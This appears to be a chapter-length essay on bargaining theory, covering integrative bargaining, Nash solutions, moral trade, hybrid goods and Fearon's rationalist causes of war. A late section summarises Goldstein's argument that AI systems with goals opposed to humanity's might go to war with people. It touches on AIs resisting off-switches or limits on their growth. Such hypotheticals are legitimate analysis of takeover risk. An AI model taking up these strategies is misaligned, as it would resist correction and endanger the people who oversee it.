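Equal division is better for both parties when they are alike, but a party with a lasting advantage could lose by it. Suppose each unit of A's arms is as effective as four of B's, perhaps because A has better technology or easier terrain to defend. In the lecture notes' model, the two still spend equal amounts, now p(1 − p)T each, and A's chance of winning, p, is 0.8. Under the proportional split of a prize of 100, each spends 16, so A keeps 64 and B keeps 4. Equal division would give A 50, which is 14 less.

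Under the proportional split, A keeps pT − p(1 − p)T = p²T, which is more than half the prize only if p is above about 0.71. A party that would win 60 percent of fights keeps 36 percent of the prize, so it would do better with an equal division even though it is the stronger side.

A party with an 80 percent chance of winning has a real objection to equal division, but it doesn't follow that the shares should depend on arms. The parties could agree on a fixed division of 80 to 20 before buying any weapons. Each would then be 16 better off than if they armed first and used the proportional split. A would still benefit from its better technology or terrain, but neither side could get a larger share by buying more weapons.

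Such an agreement needs protection, because A's advantage is worth little if A has no arms. B could seize the prize with a few weapons, and would gain by doing so unless the fight destroyed at least four fifths of it. The parties would need either an outside enforcer or enough arms to make an attack unprofitable.

Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, give the strong party a better argument. In their model, both sides first invest in resources such as weapons or legal research, and spend more later only if they fight. A very strong party may prefer to commit to fighting from the start rather than accept a settlement that splits the surplus.

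Suppose that A's effort counts three times as much as B's, and that a party's effort is the square root of its early investment times what it spends in the fight. With a prize of 100, the outcomes are:

| | A invests early | B invests early | A's chance or share | A keeps on average | B keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect to fight | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% chance | 73 | 0.1 |
| Both expect to settle | 9.4 | 9.4 | 75% share | 66 | 16 |

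B invests little if it expects a fight, because it will probably lose and will also have to spend resources on fighting. If it expects to settle, investing early improves its terms without that later spending, so it invests as much as A. Expecting a settlement therefore brings the two sides closer in strength, and A loses more from this than it saves by not fighting.

In this model, A can gain from war only by ruling out negotiation before B invests. Once both have invested, both would do better to settle. Together they keep about 81 if they expect to settle and 73 if they expect to fight, so B could compensate A in advance and still gain, but only if both trusted the deal.

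The problem gets worse if the bargaining rule favours the weaker side. When the weaker party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, Schaller and Skaperdas find that the stronger party almost always prefers to commit to conflict, even if its advantage is slight. They recommend reducing the imbalance where policy can do so, for example by having courts and other institutions treat unions and employers more evenly.

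## How can the same resources satisfy both sides?

In most of the examples so far, both sides wanted one resource for much the same reasons, so one could get more only if the other got less. Real disputes usually involve several things, and the parties rarely value them all equally. Two states might claim the same valley, one mainly for its farmland and the other mainly for its river.

The parties can use such differences by trading across issues, so that each gets more of what it values more. The values handshake between two AIs relied partly on this kind of trade. The parties can also use a single resource in a way that serves both, such as a river that turns one side's mill on its way to the other side's fields. Either way, parties who value everything linearly can gain from agreeing even if a fight would waste nothing.

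### The window in the library

In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), the American management theorist Mary Parker Follett described three ways to deal with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up so that whatever the conflict interrupted can go on. In integration, the two sides find a solution in which neither has to sacrifice anything.

Follett's example comes from a small room in the Harvard Library, where she wanted the window shut and another reader wanted it open. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off her, and the other reader wanted more air but didn't care which window it came through.

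If the two had divided the afternoon by strength, the stronger might have had the window their way for 80 percent of it. Instead, they asked what each demand was for and found a solution that did not lie between "open" and "shut".

Follett thought that only integration settles a conflict for good, because after a compromise each side still wants what it gave up and will try to get it later. She offered this as an observation about industrial and international disputes, without data. It seems at least as true of a split proportional to each side's odds of winning a fight, since either side can reopen the terms when its odds improve.

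To integrate, people have to uncover the real demands behind the stated ones and break large demands into parts. Follett thought ordinary haggling gets in the way. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women in the industry earned $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take this seriously as a single raise, so the employers still didn't know what the women thought they should earn. Follett believed people could integrate much more often than they did, though not in every conflict.

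Negotiation theorists now call this approach integrative bargaining, as opposed to distributive bargaining, in which the parties divide a fixed amount. *Getting to Yes*, the 1981 bestseller by Roger Fisher and William Ury, brought it to a wide audience and tells negotiators to focus on interests instead of positions. The book's debt to Follett is easy to miss, and *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2021) is by a reader who admits missing it. Fisher and Ury thank her in the acknowledgements for "the story of two men quarrelling in a library", although in her own version she was one of the two and mentioned no quarrel.

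### Land and water

Suppose A and B both claim a territory that contains farmland and a river, and each values the whole territory at 100. A values the farmland at 80 and the river at 20, while B values the farmland at 20 and the river at 80. For each side, half of either resource is worth half as much as all of it. A has a 0.8 chance of winning a fight, and we assume for now that fighting would destroy nothing.

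If they divide each good 80–20, their payoffs are:

- for A: 0.8 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 80
- for B: 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 20

A fight over the whole territory would give them the same payoffs on average. But if A takes all the land and B takes all the water, each gets 80. Compared with the 80–20 division, A gives up water worth 16 to it and receives land worth 16, so its payoff doesn't change. B gives up land worth 4 to it and receives water worth 64, so it gains 60.

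Tomasik describes a similar exchange between two factions racing to control the future. One wants paperclips and needs planets for their iron and carbon, while the other wants flourishing simulated lives and needs stars for their energy. To a risk-neutral faction, a given chance of winning the race is like owning that fraction of every resource. The two factions could trade planets for stars, and both would do better than by racing.

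A has no particular reason to accept 80, which it could expect from a fight, so it will probably ask for some of the water too. If A has all the land and a share w of the water, A's payoff is 80 + 20w and B's is 80(1 − w). This part of the Pareto frontier is therefore the line

u_B = 4 × (100 − u_A)

The disagreement point is (80, 20). B would rather fight than accept less than 20, so A can get at most three quarters of the water, for a payoff of 95. A would rather fight than accept less than 80, so B can get a payoff of at most 80. The four bargaining solutions are as follows.

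- **Nash:** The product of the gains is (u_A − 80) × (u_B − 20), which equals 4 × (u_A − 80) × (95 − u_A) on the frontier. It is largest halfway between 80 and 95, so A gets 87.5 and B gets 50.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky:** A can gain at most 15 and B at most 60. At (87.5, 50), each gets half of its largest possible gain.
- **Split-the-surplus:** Equal gains require u_B = u_A − 60. On the frontier, this gives A 92 and B 32, so each gains 12.
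- **Equal-sacrifice:** Equal shortfalls from 95 and 80 require u_B = u_A − 15. This gives A 83 and B 68, so each falls 12 short.

| Agreement | A's share of the land | A's share of the water | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each good 80–20 | 80% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Split-the-surplus | 100% | 60% | 92 | 32 |
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 100% | 37.5% | 87.5 | 50 |
| Equal-sacrifice | 100% | 15% | 83 | 68 |
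| Land to A, water to B | 100% | 0% | 80 | 80 |

All four solutions give A the land, so they agree on how to create the gain. They disagree about who should have it, and B's payoff is more than twice as high under one as under another. The range is this wide because water is a poor way to pay A. Each unit of payoff that A gets from the water costs B four. Under split-the-surplus, B gives up 48 of the 60 it could have gained so that A can have 12. (Split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice also depend on the assumption that the territory is worth the same 100 to both.)

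At even odds, all four solutions would give each party 80. Under the Nash solution, A's greater strength therefore gives A 7.5 more than that and B 30 less.

Money would be a better way to pay. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of money and B has some to spare. B could keep all the water and pay A 30, leaving A with 110 and B with 50. B would be as well off as under the Nash solution without payments, and A would be 22.5 better off. The four solutions would also be the same, because one party's loss would equal the other's gain.

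The odds matter less here than they did with a single resource, because even a moderately destructive fight can cancel A's advantage. If only a fraction φ of both goods would survive a fight, the disagreement point falls to (80φ, 20φ). As long as φ is above 0.8, the Nash solution gives A 50 + 37.5φ. At 0.8 this equals 80, so A gets all the land and none of the water. For any lower φ the division stays the same, because B could get more only by taking land that is worth four times as much to A as it is to B.

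| Surviving fraction φ | Split-the-surplus | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal-sacrifice | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 and 32 | 87.5 and 50 | 83 and 68 | 87.5 and 50 |
| 0.5 | 86 and 56 | 83 and 69 | 81.5 and 74 | 80 and 80 |
| 0 | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 |

If a fight would destroy a fifth of everything, the Nash solution gives the two parties equal payoffs, even though A would win four times out of five. With a single resource, the same destruction only reduced A's share from 0.80 to 0.74.

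The example also shows why people may not follow Follett's advice to put their cards on the table. Suppose A pretends to value the land and the water at 50 each, and B believes it. The Nash solution then gives A all the land and 67.5 percent of the water. A's true payoff rises from 87.5 to 93.5, while B's falls from 50 to 26.

### One use that serves both

Trading across issues still leaves the parties arguing about the water. But suppose A wants the water only to turn a mill, and the mill can stand upstream of B's fields without using up any water. Then both can have full use of the river. If A also takes the land, A gets 100 and B gets 80.

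If a fight would destroy nothing, the Nash solution gives exactly this result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-sacrifice solutions give B a small share of the land, at most a twentieth, which leaves A with at least 96 and B with between 80 and 81. Equal gains are no longer possible without waste, since A can gain only 20. The choice of solution now hardly affects B's payoff, which it used to affect heavily.

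In Tomasik's main example, the two sides use both methods at once. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the animal suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. The two groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the future. Each has an even chance of winning, so if victory is worth 100 to each and defeat 0, each expects 50 from the race.

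Many ecologists care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites, so the two groups' goals are less opposed than they seem. In a trade across issues, the welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of every species. Some ecologists might also be satisfied with simulated wildlife or lifelike robot animals that don't suffer when eaten, which would serve both groups. Tomasik supposes that such a deal would be worth 60 to each side.

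The 60s are illustrative guesses, but the reasoning works for any frontier that bulges outwards. Tomasik uses one on which the ecologists can get 100 − W²/100 when the welfarists get W. For example, if the welfarists get half of what they want, the ecologists can still get 75 percent of what they want. At even odds, the Nash solution on this curve gives the ecologists 63 and the welfarists 61, close to the figures in the story. Tomasik's 80–20 example mentioned earlier, in which the ecologists were the stronger side, uses the same curve.

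When one use of the resources serves both sides, the weaker side can also get a larger share than its chance of winning. In Tomasik's example, the AI that wants only staples has a one-in-three chance of beating the AI that wants only paperclips. Suppose staples can be designed with room for paperclips inside. The staple-maker wouldn't normally add the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in exchange for more than a third of the resources.

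Suppose that material spent on the new staples also yields half as many paperclips as it would if spent only on paperclips. Under the Nash solution, the staple-maker then gets half of the material instead of a third. The paperclip-maker's share of the material is smaller than its odds of winning, but it ends up with 75 percent of the paperclips it could have made with all the material, up from the 67 percent it expected from a fight.

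### Trading when the disagreement is moral

The ecologists and welfarists disagree about what is good. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) argues that people should often bargain over such disagreements, though they might be less willing to do so than over land. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farms treat animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat mostly out of convenience. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul's small sacrifice raises several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. As with the land and the water, each gives up something that matters more to the other.

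In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes a real trade of this kind. A vegan friend missed cheese, so Kaufman sometimes skipped meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in exchange the friend ate some cheese.

People can trade even if they hold opposite views on an issue. Ord imagines Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Like the arms in the previous section, the two donations would largely cancel out. Both also think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead.

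The trade can work even if they disagree about whose campaign is stronger. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each sees the two donations together as worth $500 to their own side. They should still make the trade if each values a dollar for Oxfam more than a quarter of a dollar for their own campaign.

The sums don't have to match either. If Christopher was going to give $10,000 and Rebecca $1,000, each can withhold $1,000, and he can still give his campaign the other $9,000. His side keeps its $9,000 lead, so he can stop wasting money on offsetting her donation without giving up any of his advantage.

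Sometimes there is nothing to swap. In another of Ord's cases, two people would achieve much more by spending a Sunday afternoon on the same project, but each would slightly rather work alone than help with the other's. If this came up every week, they could take turns. If it won't come up again, they can toss a coin, or one can help the other in return for a payment, perhaps a donation to a charity the helper prefers. In Ord's example, some deals with a payment are better for both people than any lottery, much as B could compensate A more efficiently with money than with water.

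Moral trade is still rare, and Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, although they could check up on each other occasionally or put money into escrow. It is harder to know what someone would have done without the deal. Paul might have given up meat the next year anyway, and a contract can't fix that, since he may not know himself. Strategic trading would make this problem worse. Someone who never intended to fund a gun campaign could announce a large donation just to be paid to cancel it, which would be a threat of the kind discussed earlier.

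Larger attempts have had mixed results. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to swap votes. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in return for a Nader supporter in a swing state voting for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might matter, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5 percent he needed for federal funding. Some of the sites closed for fear of prosecution, although a federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations meant for the Republicans with donations meant for the Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it went offline before anyone could trade. These cases show that some people want to make such trades, but not how much they could gain.

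### Resource-compatible aims and hybrid goods

In their Forethought essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill call two moral views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. This can be true even if one view's best use of the resources is mostly worthless on the other view.

For example, hedonists might care only about bliss, while another group cares mainly about wisdom. A society designed only for bliss might contain little wisdom, and vice versa. But the two groups could create a society whose members are very blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a shared use of resources a "hybrid good".

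They also expect large gains from simply dividing resources. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of future, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority cares about having a good home and the minority about the total amount of wellbeing. Groups could also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources, how they feel about risk, or which natural resources they value.

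A shared use can be worthwhile without being perfect. Suppose A and B value resources linearly, and each would get 100 if all of them went to its own favourite use and nothing if they all went to the other's. Putting everything into a hybrid of the two uses would give each side h. The hybrid improves on simply dividing the resources as long as h is more than 50. The table shows the Nash solution when A would win 80 percent of fights and a fight would destroy nothing.

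| Value of the hybrid to each party (h) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 83 | 25 |
| 80 | 87.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The row for 80 matches the land-and-water example, because giving A the land and B the water is also worth 80 to each. If the hybrid is worth 60 to each, the parties should put only about 42 percent of the resources into it and leave the rest to A's favourite use. If it is worth 90, they should put everything into it. Their payoffs are then equal despite the unequal odds, because A could get more only by moving resources out of the hybrid, and B would lose nine times as much as A gained.

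The gain from even a perfect hybrid is limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that if two groups with linear values each control one galaxy, sharing both can at most double what each group gets. More generally, a party that would win with probability p can multiply its payoff by at most 1/p. In the running example, A's payoff can rise by a quarter, from 80 to 100, while B's can rise fivefold. The stronger party therefore has less reason to look for a hybrid, although it may have to do its share of the work.

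Larger groups can do better if their members share even a weak preference. In another of the article's examples, a million people own one galaxy each. Everyone cares a thousand times more about simulations of themselves than about a good they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Acting separately, each person spends their galaxy on self-simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. A hybrid good would have to be nearly perfect for 100 different sets of values at once to achieve even a hundredfold gain.

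This wouldn't work for A and B. A could expect 80 from a fight, so it would agree to put everything into a shared good only if that good was worth at least 80 percent as much to it as its own favourite use. Someone who controls a millionth of the resources would accept a shared good worth a millionth as much to them as their own favourite use. This is one reason Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely. But each of the million people would prefer to keep their own galaxy while the others switch, and Forethought finds this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve without a government that can tax.

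### Where the gains run out

Hybrid goods are least promising for people who value resources linearly, care equally about all times and places, and want something very specific. If A thinks only one exact arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit, and B thinks only a different one does, a mixture is unlikely to be even half as good for both. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think two such groups would usually gain little from hybrid goods compared with each keeping its own resources.

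Getting richer could make this problem more common. Many wants take few resources to satisfy, so a bargain struck today might give most people most of what they want. Once everyone is very rich, they will already have satisfied those wants, and their remaining wants may be ones that grow in step with resources. People who agree today that health and wealth are good may also discover that they wanted them for different purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a fork in the road, where reaching one group's ideal future means giving up the other's.

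Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In an example from the same essay, Annie and Bob both care about religious worship but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than either has with Claudia, but no act of worship can serve both gods. Annie could, however, worship in a forest that Claudia wants to protect. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "narcissism of small differences". How much two groups could gain from a deal depends on whether the same resources can serve both, which one can't judge by how alike their values look.

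Some goods are only useful together. The land-and-water example assumed that A could enjoy the land without water. If neither party could farm dry land or use water without land, giving all the land to A and all the water to B would leave both with nothing they could use. Both would do better if they divided each good 80–20.

Increasing returns make agreements to divide a good harder than agreements to share it. Two agents like the one Tomasik imagines, who values a happy brain by the square of its size, might refuse to split the universe's matter. But they could both accept a single huge brain that is happy and wise if it was worth 90 percent of total victory to each, since neither would have to settle for a smaller brain. Similarly, if A and B have increasing returns to each good, giving all the land to A and all the water to B still works. If a bargain would instead divide the water, they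 should draw lots for it, because dividing it would waste much of its value.

Nothing in this section helps parties whose aims are completely opposed. If every outcome that is better for A is worse for B by the same amount, they have nothing to trade and no use of the resources can serve both. They can save only the resources they would have used in the fight. Few people disagree about everything, though. Ord's gun campaigners avoid this problem because they disagree about one bill but both support Oxfam.

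People may also refuse a trade that would benefit them by their own standards. Tomasik notes that offering someone money to give up a sacred value, such as a claim to holy land, can make them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to compromise on one sacred value if the other side compromises on another. If A is such a person, money would no longer be the best thing for B to offer, and the two would need to find another issue on which B could make a concession that A considers equally serious.

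## Why do parties end up with outcomes that are worse for both?

If A and B went to war over the land and water in the last section, both would suffer losses from a fight they could have avoided. If they divided each good 80–20, they would have peace, but A would get 80 and B 20 when another agreement could have given A 87.5 and B 50. These two lose-lose outcomes have different causes.

Fights are harder to explain, because the parties usually know beforehand that fighting will harm them both. Many historians think leaders wanted most wars and considered them worthwhile gambles. Fearon replies that this doesn't explain why they fought, because a state would gain more by getting the same terms without a war. An explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing on such terms in advance. Fearon finds three possible answers: the parties have secrets and reasons to bluff, they can't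 commit themselves to a deal, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1, and A makes B a final demand. B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2, and only B knows which. B will concede up to 0.8 plus its own cost.

If A demands 0.80, B always accepts. If A demands 0.85, B fights whenever its cost is below 0.05, which is a quarter of the time. A then expects:

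0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.8125

A does best with this demand, accepting a 25 percent risk of war for an average gain of just over 0.01. Fearon proves that the best demand carries some risk of war under broad conditions, as long as A's cost of fighting is low enough. In this example, A would make the safe demand of 0.80 if its cost of fighting were 0.2 or more.

A can't avoid the risk by asking B what war would cost it. B wants to give the answer that leads to the smallest demand, whatever the truth, so A learns nothing from the answer. B can make its resolve more believable by doing something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but this can make war more likely.

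In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders, in turn, hid how strongly they supported Austria to avoid looking like the aggressor, and for the same reason they avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Britain may not have realised until 29 July that it needed to give a stronger warning, and by then backing down had become harder for both Austria and Germany.

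Secrets can also make the parties disagree about the odds. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how good its largely untested army was. It would have compromised if Russia had too, but it had no good way to share what it knew. Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing Japan's plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

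If rational parties take calculated risks, knowing the causes of a war may not be enough to explain why it happened. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, A makes the same demand whether or not the B it faces will fight.

Secrets explain the start of a war better than its length. Skaperdas points out that both sides in the First World War soon learned from trench warfare that neither would win quickly, yet they kept fighting. Civil wars have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for the parties to learn a lot about each other.

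Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages (2010), in *Optimism and commitment*, offer a partial answer. In their model, a party reasonably believes that its opponent is probably weak and demands a share that only a weak opponent would accept. If the opponent is strong, it refuses and fighting starts. One side may then seize something valuable, such as an oil field, and claim a large share of the prize. It can't withdraw this claim, perhaps because radicals at home would object. If the claim is too large, the opponent would rather keep fighting than surrender, even though each side now knows how strong the other is. The war then continues until one side loses its hold on what it seized. In this model, a small increase in the cost of fighting doesn't make war less likely, but a large enough increase prevents it.

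### Deals that nobody can guarantee

Even parties with no secrets may fight if one of them will later have a reason to break the deal. Suppose a territory yields 1 a year, and each year's yield counts for 90 percent as much as the previous year's, so owning it for good is worth 10. Each side would lose 1 by fighting a war, and the winner would keep the territory for good. The odds are even this year, but from next year side A will have an 80 percent chance of winning.

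An equal division that lasted forever would be worth 5 to each side, while a war now would be worth 4. But once A is stronger, it will demand 90 percent of the yield, the most that B would concede rather than fight. The most A can offer B today is this year's entire yield. That plus a tenth of the yield in later years is worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks now.

Fearon stresses that B acts because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears a later attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that the growth of the Russian army would let Russia push harder against Austria in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

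A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

A concession can also create the shift in power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it.

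Concessions that shift future bargaining power need not lead to war. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where the land each holds determines its chance of winning the next war. If the odds change smoothly as land changes hands, the states never fight. Instead, one side repeatedly demands as much as the other will concede without fighting. This usually leads to a stable division if land has little effect on the odds, but it can eliminate the weaker state without a war if the effect is large. War becomes possible when a small transfer changes the odds sharply, for example because it gives one side a foothold across a river or mountain range.

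An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting. Each will attack unless it gets at least 55 percent of the prize, so no division can satisfy both. Both would prefer an equal division to war, but neither can trust the other to respect it. Fearon thinks this rarely causes a war on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage would only narrow the range of safe agreements. If the side that struck first won 55 percent of the time, any division that gave each side at least 45 percent would still be safe.

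Fearon considers indivisible prizes the least convincing of his three causes of war. In the dispute over the Spanish throne, the rival candidates could in theory have taken turns as king. Nothing about the throne itself prevented this, but it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended it at home. Princes once bought, sold and divided land freely. Nationalism later made this much harder because leaders who divided land would suffer politically, although the land itself was as easy to divide as before.

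### Fighting with nothing to hide

Slantchev shows that states could fight even if they knew everything about each other and fighting only harmed them. In his model of fighting between offers, introduced earlier, two states share a flow of benefits and could live in peace by keeping the existing division.

Suppose two parties share the benefits equally, and each can reduce the other's benefits to nothing for as long as they fight. By Slantchev's formulas, if both are very patient, almost any immediate agreement that gives one side between 25 and 75 percent could hold, depending on what each expects the other to accept. If both expect that whoever tries to end the fighting early will have to settle for about 25 percent, they may keep fighting to get half later. They could lose almost half the total value of the benefits this way, then agree on the equal division they started with.

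Neither state could do better by changing only its own plan, so neither is making a mistake. But peace is also an equilibrium in this model, so Slantchev's result shows that fully informed states might fight, not that they usually would.

Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005) lists the costs of peace as a separate cause of war, and Skaperdas models one of them, the cost of staying armed. Two equal parties contest a prize that yields 100 in every period, and each period counts for half as much as the one before. They can't make an enforceable agreement to disarm. If they keep the peace, they divide each period's yield equally but must arm again each time, because each settlement reflects what both could expect from a war. A war would settle ownership for good but permanently destroy a fifth of the prize's value.

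| | Spending on arms by each side | Yield to each side | Total value to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable disarmament | 0 | 50 every period | 100 |
| War | 40 once | Even chance of 80 every period | 40 |
| Armed peace | 40 every period | 50 every period | 20 |

Both sides would do best to disarm, but since they can't, they prefer one war to endless arming. Armed peace would be better only if the war destroyed at least a third of the prize. If the parties were more patient, and valued each period at 80 percent of the one before, the war would have to destroy at least two thirds.

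In this model, patience makes war more likely. When the parties care more about the future, a war is worth more to the winner, so they spend more on arms to maintain their bargaining positions. This contrasts with the common argument that patience helps parties cooperate because they have more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

The model assumes that the winner never faces another challenge. Wars don't always end so decisively, but Skaperdas thinks the hope of such an ending can prolong them. Near the end of the Second World War, the Allies refused the terms Japan was seeking and pressed on for total victory over the Axis powers. He attributes this partly to the Allies' wish to rule out a comeback like Germany's after the First World War. Litigants may likewise go to court because a judgment protects their future claim better than a settlement would. Skaperdas knows of no systematic study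 that compares this explanation with others across actual conflicts.

### Would sufficiently rational parties ever fight?

Fearon's proof that a range of acceptable agreements exists can suggest that sufficiently rational parties would never fight. Better reasoning would prevent some wars. Two rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning, so national pride or different analyses of the same facts wouldn't lead them to fight.

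Such mistakes may be common. Fearon notes that if secrets about military strength often mattered, leaders who met unexpectedly firm resistance should sometimes have lowered their estimate of their chances of winning. He knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

But better reasoning doesn't reveal to A how much B would lose in a war, or stop A from demanding more once it becomes stronger. In most of the examples above, the parties calculate perfectly and still fight. As discussed earlier, a rational party might also have a policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers, even though this risks leaving both sides worse off.

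The claim is more plausible for parties who can prove what they know, bind themselves to a deal, and settle on the same peaceful outcome. If fighting wastes resources and neither party likes to gamble, they should always have an agreement that both prefer to fighting. Some of the proposals discussed earlier for merging AIs assume such abilities. Two equally intelligent AIs without these abilities would face the same problems as states.

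### Could humans and AI systems go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, but argues that they would still be unusually likely to fight.

One reason is that the parties may disagree about who would win a fight. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and there is no obvious way to turn an AI system's test scores into a chance of victory. AI systems may also analyse evidence differently from people. Many people may see AI systems as tools that could never resist, and so never think of bargaining with them.

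Another reason is that AI systems may become much more powerful, perhaps suddenly, especially if they can improve themselves. Humans would then have a reason to act before the balance of power shifted, as B did in the territory example. Some possible compromises would also shift the balance, by weakening an AI that accepted an off-switch or strengthening one that won the right to improve itself.

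If a war started, it might also be harder to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both do best when both limit the war, but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

Human armies often manage this by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, which Schelling called "focal points". These work partly because both sides have similar things to lose. But AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

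Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Humans and AI systems could also publish "price lists" that match each human city with a computing centre, so that both sides would know what they would lose by attacking. Trade and property rights would give AI systems more to lose from war. He also suggests giving them a place in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other.

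Goldstein's argument about the odds is weaker if the war would be very destructive. As shown earlier, disagreement about the odds can't rule out a deal when a fight would destroy more than half the prize, although people who didn't believe AI systems could bargain might never look for one. Goldstein also says that AI systems may care little about land and physical resources, which he thinks would make the outcome of a war hard to predict. But it might also leave the two sides with less to fight over and more to trade.

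Some of his remedies conflict, too. He suggests giving AI systems their own state, but also making them loyal to different human states so that they would find it harder to act together. And if an AI wanted to become more capable, a limit on its growth could give it a reason to fight before the limit took effect.

### Two gates are worse than one

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss studied how threats affect real bargainers. In their experiment, two players ran rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt, and each tried to get a truck to its destination quickly. Part of the main road was wide enough for only one truck, so the players did best by taking turns.

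The game had three versions. In one, neither player could threaten the other. In another, Acme controlled a gate on the main road, and in the third, both players had gates. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that Acme could shut its gate when Bolt approached, force Bolt to back up, then reopen the gate and drive through.

The players earned the most together when neither had a gate, less when only Acme had one, and the least when both did. When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt, but PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) notes that Bolt still did better than when both had gates. *The Face of Bargaining* reports that players had the most trouble agreeing when both could make threats, and that only players without threats could maximise their payoffs.

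In the trucking game, people used their gates, and both parties lost time and money. The theory of binding threats predicts a different result. In the earlier $100 example, equally damaging threats cancelled out, and neither party lost anything.

The game doesn't separate the effects of making a threat from those of blocking the road. Closing a gate could put pressure on the other player, but it could also help Acme get through first. The players in the original experiment also couldn't talk to each other, so they had few ways to show what they wanted besides moving their trucks and closing their gates.

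In some later experiments, threats made the outcome worse, while in others they helped bargainers signal their intentions and coordinate. The "nuclear option" experiment described earlier supports the more pessimistic view, since the option helped neither side on average.

### Peaceful agreements that waste shared interests

People also miss out on gains when nobody makes a threat. Suppose A and B have to decide where to build a bridge, and both want it upstream. The upstream site is worth 20 to each, a site in the middle is worth 10, and the downstream site is worth nothing. If each assumes that the other wants the bridge downstream, they may compromise on the middle. Each then gets 10 instead of 20, and may think it has won a concession.

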